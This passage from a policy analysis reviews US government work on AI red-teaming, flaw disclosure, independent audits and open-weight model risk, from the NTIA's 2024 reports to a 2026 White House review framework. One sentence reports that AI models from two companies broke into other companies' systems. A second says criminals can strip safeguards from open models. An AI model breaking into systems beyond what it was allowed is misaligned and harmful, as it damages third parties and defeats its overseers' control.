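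The Council's comments of October 10, 2024, concerned mandatory reports to the government. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, proposed a rule for developers of the most powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) explained that both groups would have to report on their development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming results. The reports would be quarterly and would cover how companies protected their model weights, according to ITPro's *The US government wants big tech to prove how secure its AI*.

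Red-team results can include flaws that the developer has not yet fixed, so the Council's objections to the EU rules could apply here too, though it is not known whether the Council raised them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, thought the agency was asking for too little in its reporting requirements (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*). It wanted the quarterly reports to give a fuller picture of red-teaming results, and it asked for a confidential channel for AI company employees who had information vital to national defense.

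The agency had proposed the rule under Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said the order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime".

The Council had sent comments on that plan in March 2025. Disclose.io's *Advocacy and Activism* describes them only as comments on AI security testing and vulnerability disclosure. According to Cohen's *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*, HackerOne asked for test beds for AI red-teaming, better tools and more trained testers. The finished plan called for a center where organizations could share information about AI security threats, though nothing shows that the Council's comments led to this proposal.

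By 2026 the government had also set up Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for the growing number of software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. It checks reports, removes duplicates and helps coordinate patches, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Because it handles only software vulnerabilities, the researcher with the housing study would still need somewhere else to report the chatbot's bias.

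## What did the NTIA conclude about testing, disclosure and open weights?

In two reports, published in March and July 2024, the NTIA concluded that the government should require independent evaluation of some high-risk AI systems, support the evaluators, and leave open-weight models unrestricted while watching for new dangers. By late 2026, US developers could still publish weights freely, but the federal testing program was voluntary and covered only closed models.

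### When to require an outside check

Goodman described accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information about a system, evaluators use that information to test it, and courts, regulators and customers act on the results. The report used "audit" only for evaluations by outsiders, not for a company's review of its own model.

The NTIA still saw value in self-assessment because a company's staff have access to the material they need and use more mature methods than outside auditors do. But a company may judge itself leniently, and it often keeps the results private. The NTIA therefore wanted both self-assessment and independent evaluation, citing Trail of Bits on how public trust depends on the evaluator's independence.

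Commenters disagreed about whether to require outside evaluation. Business groups said auditors had no agreed standards to apply, and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group considered the cost modest compared with the cost of developing the system.

The NTIA supported requirements for AI that poses a high risk to people's rights or safety, in some cases both before and after release. It left agencies to decide which systems qualify. The housing chatbot from the earlier example could plausibly qualify, because people could lose a home because of biased advice.

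The NTIA acknowledged that the audit profession was too immature to examine every high-risk system, so some requirements might have to wait. It expected the requirements to make the profession grow faster. That is plausible, since companies have little reason to pay for audits that nobody demands, but imposing requirements before the standards are ready could also produce many shallow audits. To partly address this, the NTIA said auditors should disclose their methods so that others can judge them.

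Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation rejected this approach, according to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt more easily, and did not want businesses to spend resources on "hiring more auditors and lawyers."

### Support and legal protection for testers

The NTIA wanted the government to help pay for testing, including training, test data, computing power, and prizes and bounties for finding flaws. Partly for this purpose, it asked Congress to establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing for researchers. It also worried about nondisclosure agreements because they may prevent red teams from telling the public what they found.

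The report used the term "red-teaming" inconsistently. In the chapter on support, it meant stress tests by outside researchers, but the glossary adopted the broader definition from Executive Order 14110, under which testers often work with the developer. A company could meet the glossary's definition with its own staff, so money for "red-teaming" would not necessarily go to independent testers.

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter of the NTIA's accountability report, listed much the same legal risks to researchers that the Council was raising elsewhere. The agency also noted that outsiders with deep access could expose trade secrets, weaken protections against misuse or reveal personal data, so it wanted developers to vet researchers before giving them access to sensitive components.

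Few commenters discussed safe harbors, but several of those who did favored one for researchers. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) proposed a narrow safe harbor for people who audit in good faith and asked the government to scrutinize "no audit" clauses in terms of use. The Council described the same obstacle to the Copyright Office.

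The NTIA did not endorse a safe harbor. It said the options needed thorough study, with input from the people AI affects as well as the researchers who would benefit, and recommended a meeting of legal experts on AI liability in general. It took a firmer position later in 2024, when it supported a specific exemption under consideration in the Section 1201 review.

### Ideas from cybersecurity

The chapter of the accountability report closest to the Council's work is NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), which covers lessons from those two fields. Some commenters thought existing cybersecurity practices could already handle AI, some wanted to extend them, and others considered them a poor model.

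The NTIA listed several ideas from commenters, including incentives for "responsible disclosure," red-teaming exercises and bug bounties for AI flaws. Commenters also suggested a naming system for AI flaws like Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier. The NTIA called all of these "sound ideas that merit further consideration" and singled out bug bounties.

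The notes to that passage cite the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, but not the Council. The notes to the discussion of safe harbors do not cite the Council either, although a comment from it would have been especially relevant there.

One of the ideas may be on the list because of confusion over the term "responsible disclosure." In security, it is usually another name for coordinated disclosure. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group used it mainly to mean that developers and auditors publish standard documentation and test results. Both practices are useful, but a company could publish excellent documentation and still ignore an outsider who reports a flaw.

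ARVA dealt directly with flaw reports in its answers to two of the NTIA's 34 questions. Anderson summarized its proposal for a public database of AI flaws, with standard descriptions, severity scores and any known remedies. The database would cover discrimination and accidental failures as well as security flaws, so the housing study would belong in it. The Council later advised NIST that companies may need separate processes for these kinds of problem. The proposals are compatible because companies could handle reports separately and still send the results to one database.

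ARVA also considered what researchers should do when companies don't respond to reports. Researchers would tell the company first if there was evidence that it would take the report seriously and reduce the problem. If they wanted to publish without warning the company, an adjudicating body would first have to rule on the decision. That could protect the public from careless companies and reckless researchers, but it is unclear who would run the body or why researchers would wait for its ruling.

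Trail of Bits focused on audits, arguing that auditors should test a system against specific claims about what it is supposed to do, because a narrow benchmark gives little evidence of whether the system is safe for a particular use. It borrowed a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which defines the conditions in which a system should work properly. For the housing chatbot, an auditor might test the claim that it gives renters of every race equally good advice about apartments in one city.

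Trail of Bits opposed a general licensing scheme for AI. It reasoned that developers build AI systems the same way as other software, so a broad license requirement would impede the use of all software. It did accept licenses for safety-critical uses, where the evidence of safety would first have to satisfy a regulator.

The NTIA praised these ideas but made no recommendation on flaw disclosure. Its report lists bounties as an example of support for testers and suggests a national database of "adverse incidents." But none of its eight main recommendations would require companies to accept flaw reports from outside researchers.

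### What open weights add to the risk

In its July report, the NTIA assessed open-weight models by their marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It applied the same test to benefits. For decisions about restricting a future model, the risk also had to exceed that of open models already available.

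A criminal who wants to break into a company's network can already find free tools online, including Metasploit, a toolkit for carrying out attacks, and some AI models that detect software flaws. Publishing a new open-weight model adds little risk if it can do no more than these tools. The marginal risk may be large if the model can find flaws that the tools miss and the criminal can remove the safeguards that would block this use of a closed model. In 2024 the NTIA thought the biggest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar tricks, and it was unsure how much open weights would add to other kinds of attack.

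This method prevents the government from blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway. But each release raises the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The NTIA partly anticipated this problem, and said that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to release another.

The NTIA found that open weights help security researchers, because outsiders can examine a model closely, check the developer's safety claims and build defensive tools on it. It considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing of foundation models, but thought the most thorough testing also requires data and source code. Open weights also let small companies and universities work with models they could not afford to train.

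The risks included help with biological and other weapons, automated cyberattacks, and military use by rival countries that could obtain US models without paying to develop them. People were already using open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, which the safeguards on closed models could more easily prevent. But these open models were far too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so a restriction based on that definition would not have covered them.

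### The decision to wait

The NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it proposed a three-step plan for deciding later.

The first step was to collect evidence. The government would fund research, encourage audits and require them where appropriate. It would examine closed models as well as open ones, because the abilities of the best closed models tend to appear in open models months or years later. The NTIA also wanted criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and it wanted the test results made public as far as possible.

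Next, officials would compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. They would also measure what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway," the time between when a new ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one. A shorter runway would give the government less time to decide.

The third step was to act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. An appendix illustrates this choice with a grid for weapons, which the NTIA offered as an example rather than actual policy. If someone with a specialized master's degree could use a model to make a weapon from legally unrestricted materials, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only someone with a doctorate could do it, and the materials were already heavily regulated, the government might do nothing.

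The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Council's parent body, welcomed the report in a 2024 post. It said the plan was consistent with sound cybersecurity policy and described the threshold for intervention as relatively high. The post gives the Center's view, not the Council's. It also called the document "a report supporting open models," which is a little stronger than the NTIA's finding that the evidence was insufficient either way.

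### The case for withholding the most dangerous models

Some commenters wanted the government to act sooner. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to better predict when highly capable AI would arrive. The NTIA reported a related argument that restrictions could make it harder for people to design biological weapons and for rival countries to build on US research.

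The strongest argument for restricting the most dangerous models is that waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late. The NTIA conceded that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but the government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary.

The NTIA replied that restrictions would slow safety research and cut off some of the evidence needed to judge the risk, and that they might push developers abroad. They would also achieve little if other countries allowed similar models. Some commenters thought the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights.

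These objections are more convincing against a broad ban than against a narrow one. A rule covering only models that had failed a test for weapons or hacking ability would not affect most open research, and the NTIA acknowledged that targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks. The NTIA's alternative also depended on monitoring that did not yet exist, and its report said the government lacked the capacity to track many of the risks and respond to them.

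### US policy since 2025

The NTIA's reports remained available as advice after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but they lost much of their backing because the order had given NIST much of the testing work that the NTIA wanted to build on. It is unclear whether any agency later set the thresholds or measured the runway.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide how to release their work. This had the same result for developers as the NTIA's recommendation, but the NTIA wanted to keep weights available while it gathered evidence, whereas the plan treated open models as an asset to American business and influence.

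Testing returned to the agenda in June 2026, when Trump signed an order allowing the government to get access to certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Officials described the details to leading AI companies in August. Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) that the framework asks developers to submit only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Submission is voluntary, and open-weight models from US companies are exempt. Xinhua added that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

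This is close to the reverse of the NTIA's advice on testing, which was to identify the models that needed tests before their weights became public. The government has also been less open about its methods. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had still not done so by September.

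One reason to start with closed models is that their abilities give early warning of what open models will do, though the warning helps only if someone acts on it before an open model catches up. Xinhua noted that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The NTIA's comparison with free hacking tools is therefore a weaker argument for openness than it was in 2024.

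The White House has controlled closed models much more tightly. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also has not made open models a national security priority. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that they were missing from its August list of 15 critical technologies.

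The reported terms of the framework include testing by the government, but not access or legal protection for independent researchers, whom the NTIA had wanted to support. The White House's AI task force, which adopted its charter in October, could still change that. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to finish, which would be about February 2027.
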